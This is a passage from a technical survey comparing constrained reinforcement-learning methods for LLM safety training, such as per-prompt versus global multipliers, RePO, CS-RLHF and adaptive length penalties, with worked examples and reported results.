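If the algorithm combines reward and cost before standardizing, the multiplier in this simple group determines which response the policy favors but not how strongly. Standardizing reward and cost separately lets the multiplier gradually change the strength of that preference, but it removes the difference between the two prompts. Refusing A lowers the cost by only 0.5, compared with 2 for B, and dividing each difference by its own standard deviation makes them equal. A global multiplier of 2 then trains the model to refuse the benign prompt as strongly as the hazardous one.

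Separate multipliers would fix this, because A's multiplier would be zero. Setting the cost to 1 for unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones would also fix it. Both responses to A would then cost 0, so the cost would have no effect on A, as long as the code treats a standard deviation of zero as no signal.

### Constrained GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use yes-or-no costs and separate standardization together. Each limit then sets how often a violation may occur. The method has one global multiplier per constraint and normalizes the multipliers so that they and the weight on reward sum to 1:

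$$A_i=\lambda_R Z_{R,i}-\sum_k\lambda_k Z_{C_k,i},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R}+\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

$Z$ denotes a standardized reward or cost, and the adjustable $z$ values determine the weights. One constraint can receive nearly all the weight if necessary, but the total weight can't grow.

The main comparison is with combining the raw scores first and then standardizing the result. This gives standardized cost $k$ an effective weight of $\lambda_k\sigma_{C_k}/\sigma_S$, so a constraint whose cost varies little within the group has little influence even if its multiplier is high. The common denominator $\sigma_S$, which Girgis and colleagues also blame, changes whenever any multiplier does. It scales reward and cost equally within a group, so it can't alter the balance between them, but it does alter how much each prompt contributes to a batch.

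The first test of both versions used a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running its battery low. Each type of violation was allowed at a rate of up to 1%. With separate standardization, the violation rates rose toward these limits. Combining the scores before standardizing them pushed both rates almost to zero early on, even though the learned multipliers were small, and results varied more across the five seeds.

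In the second test, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model learned to plan driving routes. The constraints required 99% compliance in avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on drivable road and driving in the right direction. On a hard test set of real scenes, separate standardization raised the overall driving score from 0.651 before reinforcement learning to 0.774, compared with 0.743 for combining first and 0.737 for PPO-Lagrangian. On synthetic scenes that test recovery from mistakes, PPO-Lagrangian did best, with 0.536 against 0.516. No method reached 99% on all three constraints. With separate standardization, compliance on the real scenes was 95.7%, 92.8% and 98.9%.

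The third test used grade-school math problems. The reward favored short solutions, and the constraints were correctness, the required format and a whole-number answer. GDPO, one of the baselines, also standardizes each signal separately but doesn't learn multipliers. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average length in tokens in parentheses.

| Model size | Constrained GRPO | Combining scores first | GDPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
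|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 71.2% (293) | 64.0% (247) | 62.9% (297) | 60.4% (347) |
| 3 billion | 80.2% (350) | 75.1% (335) | 77.0% (330) | 64.2% (753) |
| 7 billion | 88.7% (257) | 73.1% (120) | 76.8% (127) | 89.1% (328) |

At 7 billion parameters, Constrained GRPO's solutions were twice as long as those from combining rewards and costs before standardizing, which may account for some of its accuracy. The comparison at 3 billion parameters is cleaner because the lengths are within 5% of each other, and Constrained GRPO's accuracy is still 5 points higher. These results are decent evidence for standardizing rewards and costs separately when costs are yes-or-no. The experiments didn't cover safety in text, graded costs or a multiplier for each prompt.

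### HIPO

HIPO applies a similar method to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, maximize usefulness to the user while requiring an average compliance score of at least 0.7 with the system prompt. Another language model grades compliance and usefulness separately on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined advantage is $A_{\text{user}}+\lambda A_{\text{sys}}$, where $\lambda$ is a single global multiplier, and the update is

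$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\lambda-\eta\Big(\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G r_{\text{sys}}^{(i)}-0.7\Big)\Big),$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group and $\eta$ is the step size.

As printed, the rule averages over one prompt's group, although the accompanying text describes a batch average. Storing a separate $\lambda$ for each prompt would be the only change needed to turn it into per-prompt dual ascent. The *HIPO* paper argues that treating each prompt's requirements as a fixed objective is impractical because there would be too many objectives. But a table of multipliers for its 1,800 training prompts would take about 7 kB. Estimating the multipliers from a few graded responses would be harder than storing them.

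In half of the 200 prompt pairs in HIPO's test set, the user's request conflicted with the system prompt. Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, compliance was 0.68 to 0.70 on conflicting pairs and 0.72 to 0.77 on the others. Phi-3 scored 0.68 and 0.74, so its average met the limit but the harder half missed it. One multiplier per category would correct this kind of small shortfall. Scores for individual prompts could vary much more than these averages do.

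On conflicting pairs, HIPO raised Qwen3-8B's compliance from 0.60 to 0.70 and its usefulness from 0.27 to 0.72. Llama-3.2-3B trained for compliance alone scored 0.85 for compliance and 0.21 for usefulness on such pairs, compared with 0.70 and 0.56 under HIPO. HIPO enforces its constraint only in expectation, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

Because HIPO's scores are graded, it is also subject to the side effect of separate standardization. When every response to a prompt complies, a difference between 0.90 and 0.95 gets as much weight as a difference between 0.1 and 0.9 on another prompt.

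### LARA

LARA, the decoding-time method of Chittepu and colleagues, uses a small calibration set to choose one multiplier for all prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B, this multiplier was 0.6. Selecting among several complete responses by the score $R-0.6\,C$ put the average cost at the limit. Smaller multipliers pushed the average cost above the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

LARA can also guide a model token by token, but only as a heuristic, because the formula for $\lambda$ assumes complete responses. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. They suggest resampling the calibration set many times and using one of the higher multipliers obtained. This guards against an unlucky calibration set but still applies the same weight to benign and hazardous prompts.

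The multiplier's measured effect depended on the judge. With separate reward and cost models as judges, harmfulness was high at $\lambda=0$ and much lower at 0.6. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed between 0, 0.6 and 2. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the evaluation models, so both of its ratings may have reflected overall quality. Chittepu and colleagues prefer the evaluation models for this reason, but an evaluation model from the same family as the training signal could also exaggerate the benefit. By both measures, fine-tuning with Safe RLHF gave a better balance of helpfulness and safety than any decoding-time method they tested.

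LARA needs its multiplier in deployment, so a table of multipliers for the training prompts would not help with new prompts. A prompt-dependent version would have to predict the multiplier with a network or solve for it at inference time. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* solves for it at every step of every response.

### Trials with a multiplier for each example

A limited search of papers up to October 2026 found no reinforcement-learning run that trains a language model and learns a separate multiplier for each prompt from sampled safety costs, but such a run may exist.

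The closest trial is the supervised fine-tuning by Hounie and colleagues, which stores a multiplier for each example in a table. Its constraints use exact probabilities, so the updates have none of the sampling noise described above. The algorithm takes a few gradient steps on the model and then updates the multipliers, using an augmented Lagrangian with a fixed-strength quadratic term. Multipliers for the 12,000 examples in the safety data would need about 48 kB. Each experiment fitted in a quarter of one data-center GPU.

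The model with 96% harmless responses, trained with per-example multipliers, had a KL divergence of 0.2 from the helpful reference model on ordinary instructions. Training with a single multiplier on the average gave 53% harmless responses and a divergence of 0.37 at one setting of the limit, and 78% and 5 at another. The harmlessness figures for the average limit are uncertain by 10 to 30 points, but per-example multipliers were better on both measures. This is the best available evidence that a plain table of multipliers can work in a language model, at least when the constraint is free of noise.

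The version with relaxed limits also has a useful safeguard for a table. With a quadratic relaxation cost of strength $b$, each update includes a term that shrinks the multiplier. A prompt that keeps exceeding its limit by $v$ then settles at a multiplier of $2bv$ and doesn't grow forever. (The update that Hounie and colleagues print divides the shrinking term by an extra factor of $b$, which contradicts their own proof. At the strengths they tested, 10 and 20, the printed version would shrink multipliers 10 or 20 times too weakly.)

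*Feasible Learning* (2025) also sets a limit for every training example. One of its experiments uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The limit requires the model to favor the preferred response by a minimum amount in every pair. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives a Lagrangian with a multiplier for each prompt and pair, and its constraints also set a minimum margin between the two responses. Each response's total adds the multipliers from pairs where people preferred it and subtracts those from pairs where they rejected it. This total acts somewhat like extra reward. In both papers, the constraints apply to preferences rather than to the average cost of sampled responses.

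*TROLL* (2025) does use state-dependent multipliers in reinforcement learning of language models, but to limit how far the policy moves in one update. For each token position, it solves for a multiplier $\eta$ that mixes the new distribution over next tokens with the old one:

$$\pi\;\propto\;\tilde\pi^{\,1/(1+\eta)}\;\pi_{\text{old}}^{\,\eta/(1+\eta)}.$$

When $\eta$ is zero, the new distribution $\tilde\pi$ is unchanged, and a large $\eta$ returns it to the old one. The model computes both distributions exactly, so there is again no sampling noise and nothing to store between updates.

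### Length penalties that depend on difficulty

Reasoning models often write more than they need to, and a uniform penalty per token is a poor remedy. *PACE* (2026) shows why by bounding the penalty. Suppose a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and an immediate wrong answer gets 0. If the shortest correct solution has 10,000 tokens, the penalty must stay below 0.0001 per token for solving the problem to score higher than giving up. A 500-token solution to an easy problem then loses less than 0.05, which is a weak incentive to shorten it. This resembles the case for separate safety multipliers, since one weight can't suit both kinds of prompt.

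Several methods therefore set the penalty from the share of correct responses in the prompt's group. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) does this during training, without manual difficulty labels. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on a correct response by $s^\gamma$, where $s$ is the problem's solve rate. With $\gamma=1$ and eight responses, the factor is 0.875 if seven are correct and 0.125 if one is. Responses cut off at the maximum length always receive the full penalty, so the model can't benefit from reaching the limit. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a factor that levels off as the number of correct responses grows. *CODA* (2026) describes a similar method, ASRR, and warns that it may trade accuracy for shorter responses.

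*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) groups prompts instead of giving each one a separate weight. It sorts them into easy, medium and hard by how many responses are correct, and gives each group its own target length, which changes during training. This is close to having one multiplier per group, except that a prompt can change groups as the model improves.

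These methods show that a penalty can vary by prompt in group-relative training without a table or an extra network. They recompute the weight on each visit to a prompt, so an error doesn't carry over to the next visit as it would with a stored multiplier. The solve rate from eight responses is still a rough estimate, with a standard error of up to 0.18. But a fixed formula sets the weight, so it doesn't keep rising until the policy meets a limit. A safety penalty based on the share of unsafe responses would shrink as the policy approached the limit, as in a controller that keeps no running total of the error.

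*Leash* (2025) adjusts its length penalty by dual ascent toward a target length, and reports a better balance between accuracy and length than with a constant penalty. It appears to use a single weight for all prompts. Giving each difficulty group its own weight, also updated by dual ascent, would be an easy first experiment, because response length can be measured exactly and training would sample each group thousands of times.

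## Getting per-prompt safety from a single penalty weight

A developer can avoid storing multipliers altogether by changing the cost instead of the weight. Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues used to expose safety compensation, keeps one weight but applies it only to the positive part of the cost, $C^+=\max(C,0)$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)^+\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

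A response with a cost of −10 now counts the same as one with a cost of 0. The two prompts with costs of −10 and +5 average 2.5 instead of −2.5, so the first no longer offsets the second. In effect, the weight on cost is zero for every safe response and $\lambda$ for every unsafe one.

In the earlier example with benign prompt A and hazardous prompt B, a single weight of 4.94 on the rectified cost gives a policy that answers A 88% of the time and B 5% of the time. Separate multipliers gave the same result with a rectified cost and a limit of 0.05. A single weight is enough here because no response to A is unsafe.

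### The RePO update

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, generate a response to each with the current policy, and score the responses for reward and cost.
2. Put the responses with $C\le0$ in a safe group and the rest in an unsafe group.
3. Update the policy to increase
$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\Big[\sum_{\text{safe}}L_R+\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\big(L_R-\lambda L_C\big)\Big],$$
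where $L_R$ and $L_C$ are PPO's usual objectives for reward and cost.
4. Add $\alpha$ times the batch average of $C^+$ to $\lambda$, but stop at a cap $\lambda_{\max}$.
5. Update the two critics, which predict reward and cost.

RePO applies the factor $1/(1+\lambda)$ only to the unsafe group, which keeps that group's objective on the same scale as the safe group's. Safe RLHF divides the loss for the whole batch by $1+\lambda$, so a large multiplier also weakens the reward signal from safe responses.

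The scaling also changes the effect of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 15 makes the penalty 15 times as large in the formula at the start of this section, but in the actual update it raises the weight on an unsafe response's cost from 0.5 to 0.94 and lowers the weight on its reward from 0.5 to 0.06. So a larger $\lambda$ mostly stops the policy from learning to make unsafe responses more helpful.

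Peng and colleagues split the batch because PPO uses advantages, which compare a response with what the critic expected. A response can have a lower cost than expected and still be unsafe, so rectifying the advantage would not identify the unsafe responses.

But the split has its own flaw, at least in the algorithm as printed, where the cost critic learns from the signed cost. Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt are safe half the time (cost −1), mildly unsafe a quarter of the time (cost +1), and very unsafe a quarter of the time (cost +9), for an average cost of 2. If a whole response counts as one action, the mildly unsafe response has a cost advantage of −1, so the cost term pushes the policy toward it. The safe response gets no push from the cost term.

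Rectifying the cost first and then computing advantages for every response would avoid this. The average rectified cost is 2.5, so the safe response would get a push of 2.5 and the mildly unsafe one a push of 1.5. This method is also simpler because it needs no split. In group-relative training, it means replacing $C_i$ with $C_i^+$ in the score. This suggestion follows from the arithmetic, and the RePO experiments didn't test it.

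### A weight that only rises

The average of $C^+$ is never negative, so $\lambda$ never falls. Peng and colleagues kept $\lambda$ between 1 and 15 for Alpaca-7B, with a step size of 0.1, and between 1 and 80 for Llama3.2-3B, with a step size of 0.05.

$\lambda$ can rise quickly. Alpaca-7B had an average cost of 6.24 on the test prompts before training, and the average positive part must be at least that high. On similar training prompts, $\lambda$ would go from 1 to 15 in at most 23 batches if the policy didn't improve. $\lambda$ still rises if the policy improves, because the cost model makes mistakes. If it wrongly gives 2% of responses a cost of +1, 1,000 batches add 2 to $\lambda$ even if every response is safe. For a long run, the cap is therefore probably the setting that matters, and RePO behaves like a fixed penalty with a short warm-up.

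Peng and colleagues state that $\lambda$ is a non-decreasing penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier. A multiplier measures how much more reward a slightly looser limit would allow, and it falls when there is slack, while RePO's $\lambda$ is a running total of past violations. They also argue that strong duality, on which Safe RLHF's updates rely, is very likely to fail when the limit applies to every response, because such limits don't necessarily satisfy Slater's condition, which requires some policy to be strictly below the limit. No policy can be in the rectified form, because an average of non-negative numbers can't be below zero.

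Slater's condition is sufficient for strong duality but not necessary, and in the simplest language-model case the duality survives in a weaker form. Take prompt B alone, with $\beta=1$. The best policy that is never unsafe always refuses, which earns no reward and incurs a KL penalty of $\ln2$, for an objective of −0.693. The dual function is

$$\log\frac{e^{2-\lambda}+1}{2},$$

which is −0.645 at $\lambda=5$ and −0.6928 at $\lambda=10$. It approaches −0.693 but never reaches it. There is no gap between the two problems, but there is also no finite multiplier, and any finite weight leaves some chance of an unsafe answer. The same holds whenever each prompt has finitely many responses, at least one of them safe, and the policy can treat prompts separately.

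The equivalence theorem for RePO avoids this problem by choosing $\lambda$ after the policy. Any policy that ever gives an unsafe response then receives an infinite penalty, so only policies that meet the strict limit remain. The theorem does not cover alternating updates with a capped $\lambda$.

Rectification has also been useful outside language models. In constrained problems where the environment itself is uncertain, Ma et al. (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning Without Strong Duality*, prove convergence for a rectified method and test it in a grid world. (This is a different team from the one behind FAC.)

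A developer who wants a true multiplier could allow a small average violation, such as $\mathbb{E}[C^+]\le0.05$, and use ordinary dual ascent, which lowers the weight when there is slack. This would bring back a limited form of compensation, because prompts with no violation would leave room for violations on others. If a tenth of the prompts are hazardous, their violations could average 0.5.

### Results against Safe RLHF and SACPO

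Peng and colleagues posted the RePO paper in October 2024 and revised it in February 2025, and it appeared at NeurIPS later that year. The figures here come from the preprint. The baselines are Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO applies DPO separately for helpfulness and safety, and it also targets average safety.

| Model and method | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Average cost | Change in average reward |
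|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 43.99% | 23.74% | 6.24 | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −12.50 | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | 80.72% | 59.50% | −8.32 | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | −13.85 | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 41.59% | 21.98% | 7.51 | – |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −6.92 | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | 53.73% | 24.95% | 4.12 | +2.90 |
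| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | −12.43 | +0.16 |

RePO trained against the same cost model that judged these responses, so the first column partly measures how well the policy learned to satisfy that model. This is especially unfair to SACPO, which learns from preference pairs and never optimizes against the cost model. GPT-4o (which the paper mostly calls GPT-4) is a more independent judge. It scored responses to 518 prompts from five sets and rated far fewer of the responses safe, but it also put RePO first on both models.

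The overall GPT-4o figure combines results that vary widely across prompt sets. For Alpaca-7B, RePO's safe share was 94% on prompts from the dataset used in training but only 49% on questions about physical safety, such as a request to explain why holding soda in your mouth for an hour removes plaque. Safe RLHF's share on the physical safety questions was 22%. On 40 controversial topics, SACPO did better than RePO, 80.5% to 67.5%. Although RePO is designed to keep responses safe on every prompt, about half its responses to the physical safety questions were unsafe, probably because its cost model or its training prompts covered that category poorly.

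In direct comparisons, GPT-4o preferred RePO's responses to Safe RLHF's more often than the reverse on nine of ten combinations of model and prompt set, and the tenth was a tie at 42% each. The judging criteria included level of detail, which could favor longer responses. None of the five prompt sets was designed to measure refusals of benign requests, which would reveal an overcautious policy.

RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than the rectification, although Peng and colleagues describe their comparison as an ablation of it. For Alpaca-7B, both baselines were models that other teams had already released. For Llama3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained Safe RLHF themselves with the same range for $\lambda$, but RePO's policy learning rate was 2.5 times as high. RePO also multiplied the reward objective by 0.05 and left the cost objective unscaled, while the listed settings for Safe RLHF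 include no such scaling. So even with a weight of 1, RePO counted the cost of an unsafe response 20 times as much as its reward.

What may be the most telling comparison, though the paper doesn't emphasize it, is on Alpaca-7B, where Safe RLHF and RePO had similar average costs (−12.50 and −13.85) but 9.42% and 3.92% of their responses, respectively, were unsafe. If RePO had only pushed harder on the average cost, one would expect a larger difference in average cost and a smaller difference in the share of unsafe responses. This suggests that rectification itself helps, but the evidence is modest because the two models came from different training runs.

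### Rectifying the average instead

CS-RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, also has a rectified penalty and a single weight, but it rectifies at a different point:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[C]-d\big).$$

The penalty averages the costs before taking the positive part. For the prompts with costs of −10 and +5, the penalty is zero, so the safe prompt can still compensate for the unsafe one. The weight $\lambda$ is fixed, but it applies only when the average exceeds the limit, and then it applies to the cost of every response, including the safe ones.

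A stronger fixed weight doesn't solve this. With prompts A and B and the original signed costs, enforcing the average limit takes a multiplier of about 0.35. Any fixed weight above that, whether 1 or 100, leads to the same optimum, in which the policy answers hazardous prompt B 78% of the time. This happens because the penalty disappears as soon as the average reaches the limit. With RePO, a higher weight always reduces harmful answers to B.

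The actual CS-RLHF cost model reduces this problem somewhat because its outputs are between 0 and 1, so no response can do much to offset the cost of others. But with a limit of 0.1, a policy could still give a response with a cost of 1 to every tenth prompt if all its other responses had a cost of 0.

Pandit and colleagues prefer a fixed weight because it removes the dual updates, and they call tuning a separate dual variable for each prompt "tedious". They also state a guarantee that if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. The printed lower bound on $\lambda$ is too small by a factor of two. Suppose a safe response earns $-R_{\max}$ and an unsafe one earns $R_{\max}$ but exceeds the limit by $1.5\epsilon$. At $\lambda=R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the penalty on the unsafe response is $1.5R_{\max}$,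 so it still scores higher. The weight has to be at least $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$, which is 2,000 when $R_{\max}=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. In the experiments, they chose a moderate $\lambda$ by trial without using $R_{\max}$, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the trained model.

The empirical results are positive but provide little evidence about the penalty's effect. Human judges compared responses to 1,172 prompts and found CS-RLHF more harmless than Safe RLHF in 677 cases and less harmless in 455. They found it more helpful in 602 cases and less helpful in 503. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, CS-RLHF's own cost model rated 106 of its responses safe and only 22 of Safe RLHF's. The gap was much smaller when humans judged responses to XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful requests with benign ones containing alarming words. CS-RLHF gave 416 correct responses out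 of 450, and Safe RLHF gave 400. CS-RLHF replaced both the cost model and the objective, and its better cost model could explain all of these differences.

### Excluding unsafe responses in preference data

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) builds the safety constraint into DPO. According to a third-party summary, its ideal policy gives every unsafe response a probability of zero. This policy is safe on every prompt, and RePO's formula approaches it as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

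Training works toward this policy by editing the preference pairs. It keeps a pair unchanged if the preferred response is safe, swaps the labels if the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. The summary reports that this editing accounts for most of the safety gain, and that adding a safety margin to other versions of DPO helps only a little.

A trained network won't reach zero probability because it learns from a finite set of pairs. If a hazardous prompt only appears with two unsafe responses, its pairs are dropped, so it contributes nothing to training and its safety depends on what the model learns from other prompts. Safety labels also don't record severity, so a mildly unsafe response has the same effect as a catastrophic one.

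### Confidence and distribution limits

HC-RLHF, the high-confidence method mentioned earlier, guards against accepting a policy that seems to meet the average limit only because of a lucky test sample. According to Chittepu and colleagues, its guarantee comes from the Seldonian framework, a family of methods that accept a trained model only if it passes a statistical test. The guarantee covers the average and does not ensure that the policy meets the limit on any given prompt.

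Suppose 1,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.5, a standard deviation of 4 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The 95% upper bound on the true average is about −0.29, so the model passes with a limit of 0, even though about 45% of its responses cost more than 0 and are therefore unsafe. Testing the share of unsafe responses in the same way would be more informative. With 20 unsafe responses in 1,000, a developer could be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3%, though those failures could all come from the same few prompts.

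Chittepu and colleagues note that RAD enforces its dominance condition with optimal transport, a method for comparing distributions. The simplest kind of dominance requires the share of responses above any given cost to be no higher than in a comparison distribution. This improves on a limit on the mean because a few very safe responses can't offset a larger number of unsafe ones.

But a distribution doesn't record which prompt each cost came from. Suppose the comparison model's costs are +5 on one prompt and −10 on another, and the new policy's are −10 on the first and +5 on the second. The two distributions are identical, so the new policy passes, even though a prompt that used to get a safe response now gets an unsafe one.

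### What separate prices would add

RePO already removes the offsetting between prompts that per-prompt multipliers are meant to prevent, but it can't vary the penalty weight by prompt. The table adds two prompts to the earlier pair. Prompt B2 is hazardous, and its harmful answer has a higher reward, 6. Prompt D is harmless, but the cost model mistakenly gives its answer a cost of +0.2, as might happen with a question about lock-picking in a novel. Each prompt also has a refusal with a reward of 0 and no rectified cost. The reference model chooses each response half the time, and $\beta=1$. The separate multipliers hold each prompt's average rectified cost to 0.05.

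| Prompt | Answer's reward | Answer's rectified cost | Answered, single weight 4.94 | Answered, single weight 8.94 | Answered, separate multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (benign) | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% (0) |
| B (hazardous) | 2 | 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 5% (4.94) |
| B2 (tempting) | 6 | 1 | 74% | 5% | 5% (8.94) |
| D (misjudged) | 2 | 0.2 | 73% | 55% | 25% (15.5) |

The numbers in parentheses are the multipliers. At a weight of 4.94, which is enough for B, the policy still gives the harmful answer to B2 about three quarters of the time. With separate multipliers, each prompt gets the right weight without anyone having to know in advance how strongly the reward favors its harmful answer.

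Per-prompt multipliers could also show a developer which prompts need the strongest penalties, and B2's higher multiplier would show that safety there requires giving up an especially large amount of reward. RePO's single weight shows only that violations have occurred somewhere, and it provides no further information once it reaches its cap.

### The case for keeping one weight

The same table is also an argument against separate multipliers. Raising the single weight to 8.94 fixes B2 too, and the only side effect on B is that the policy refuses a harmful request almost always instead of 95% of the time, which few developers would mind. A high weight does harm on prompts like D, where the cost model is wrong, but separate multipliers do worse there. They enforce the limit whether or not the modeled cost is correct, which reduces the answer rate on D to 25%.

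A training loop that already scores each response can also locate violations without per-prompt multipliers, by recording the average $C^+$ for each prompt. This doesn't affect the policy. The average doesn't show how much reward the policy would lose by fixing the violations, but a multiplier estimated from three noisy visits doesn't show that reliably either.

RePO adds only one operation on the cost and a cap on the weight to an existing pipeline. Per-prompt multipliers need storage, starting values, a carefully chosen step size and a rule for infeasible prompts, and using a network to produce them adds spillover and forgetting. Peng and colleagues got most of their gain over an average limit without any of this, though they didn't test whether separate multipliers would improve on RePO. Given what is known now, a rectified cost with one weight is the better first choice.

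Separate multipliers make more sense when the goal is to hold a cost at a set level rather than minimize it. For example, an assistant that answers medical questions may have to accept some risk to be useful. Separate weights could also help when the cost model is reliable on some topics but not others. The developer could then set a lower rectified weight by hand for the unreliable categories, since dual ascent would raise the weight where the cost model gives false alarms.

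## Judging whether a run is stable and worth its cost

Per-prompt multipliers are updated by dual ascent, as a global one is, but each update uses far fewer responses. If global multipliers are hard to keep stable in language-model training, per-prompt ones will probably be harder. Published results on global multipliers seem to conflict, mostly because the studies differ in step size, update order and the kind of cost.

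### The claim that primal-dual training fails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, state that primal-dual methods, which update the policy and the multiplier together, "often fail to converge". They cite earlier work for this and don't test such a method themselves. Their own method, constrained alignment via iterative dualization (CAID), takes much longer turns:

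1. Generate 64 responses to each of 600 prompts with the current policy, and update the multiplier from the average safety score.
2. Train the policy for a full epoch at the new multiplier, using DPO on synthetic preferences.

The starting multiplier comes from the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues, which solves for it before training. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with CAID on Alpaca-7B, using the same number of epochs and seven targets for improvement in the average safety score, from 3 to 9 points. CAID came closer to the targets, while the one-shot method tended to fall short of the low ones and overshoot the high ones. CAID's responses also scored as more helpful at a given level of safety. Correcting the multiplier during training therefore seems to help, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary dual ascent would have done worse.

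CAID also handled two multipliers at once, for harmlessness and humor, and roughly met both requirements in most of 14 combinations. This is mildly encouraging for category multipliers. Estimating per-prompt multipliers this way would take far more responses. One CAID update uses 38,400, while sampling 64 for each of the dataset's roughly 27,000 training prompts would take about 1.7 million.

### The gap caused by shared weights

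The one-shot method misses its targets partly because it assumes that the policy can treat every prompt separately. Zhang and colleagues measure how far a real network is from this ideal by a number $\nu$. For any policy, some setting of the weights must match its response probabilities, and its KL divergence from the reference model, to within $\nu$. If training finds the best weights for the multiplier $\lambda^*$ solved in advance, the average safety score differs from the ideal optimum by at most

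$$\sqrt{2L\,(M+\beta+M\lambda^*)\,\nu},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible score and $L$ is the greatest curvature of the dual function. Because of the square root, halving this bound requires a network that is four times as close to the ideal.

The bound is loose. With $M=20$, $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda^*=1$, a cost variance of 16 (so $L=160$) and $\nu=0.01$, it allows an error of 11 points, more than any of the seven required improvements. The bound shows which quantities the gap depends on, but it doesn't guarantee that the gap is small.

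By a related bound, shared weights lower the best value of the Lagrangian by at most $(M+\beta+M\lambda)\,\nu$. The same argument works for separate multipliers, with $\lambda$ replaced by the average multiplier over prompts. A few prompts whose multipliers keep growing can therefore loosen the bound for the whole run.

### Oscillation and the order of updates

The theory of Du and colleagues, like most earlier guarantees, covers a policy picked at random from all training rounds rather than the final policy, which a developer would deploy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives a method whose final policy converges to the optimum if the policy can treat prompts separately, and to a neighborhood of the optimum if the policy is a neural network.

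The method predicts the next update and then corrects it. The 7-billion-parameter implementation applies this only to the multiplier, replacing its latest gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. The sum of these corrected gradients over a run equals the sum of the ordinary gradients plus the latest one. This is the earlier PI controller with equal gains, applied to the logarithm of the multiplier.

In a toy problem from the paper, ordinary updates kept oscillating while optimistic updates converged. The policy chooses between one response with reward 1 and cost 0.7 and another with reward 0 and cost −0.3. Expected cost is limited to 0, so the policy can give the first response at most 30% of the time. The KL strength is 0.05 and both step sizes are 0.6.

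The order of updates matters a lot here. Near the optimum, a linear approximation with natural-gradient steps (the kind the paper analyzes) gives these results:

- If the policy and the multiplier each respond to the other's previous value, errors grow by about 2% per update.
- If the multiplier responds to the policy that has just changed, errors shrink by about 1.5% per update.

The paper's motivating example uses simultaneous updates, but the usual Safe RLHF loop measures cost after the policy step. A KL strength above about 0.13 would also stop the growth in the simultaneous case.

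The paper's larger experiment trains Alpaca-7B with deliberately aggressive settings. The table compares these settings with those Du and colleagues list for the final Safe RLHF model and for their own adaptive run.

| Run | Policy learning rate | Multiplier step size |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, final model | 0.00000965 | 0.04 |
| Optimistic and ordinary updates compared | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| Adaptive primal-dual DPO | 0.00003 | 0.5 |

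The policy learning rate was five times that of Safe RLHF, and the multiplier step was more than 12 times as large. At these settings, ordinary updates ended with worse safety, while the optimistic version met the limit. The results appear only in plots, and the same models supplied the training signal and scored the results. They suggest that the optimistic method tolerates bad settings, which is useful, but they don't suggest that ordinary updates fail at sensible settings.

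### An adaptive length penalty that worked

The clearest success for a global multiplier in these studies comes from limiting response length. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, trained small reasoning models with GRPO under an average token budget $B$. The policy pays only for tokens above the budget:

$$\text{score}=r-\lambda\max\Big(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\Big),$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $L$ the response length. The multiplier responds to the signed average, $\bar L/B-1$, so it can fall when responses are short. A cap keeps a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one.

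The table compares the adaptive multiplier with fixed weights on DeepScaleR-1.5B under a 1,000-token budget. Accuracy and length are averages over four math benchmarks.

| Weight on length | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| 0.001 | 46.76% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.58% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.53% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.05% | 1,643 |

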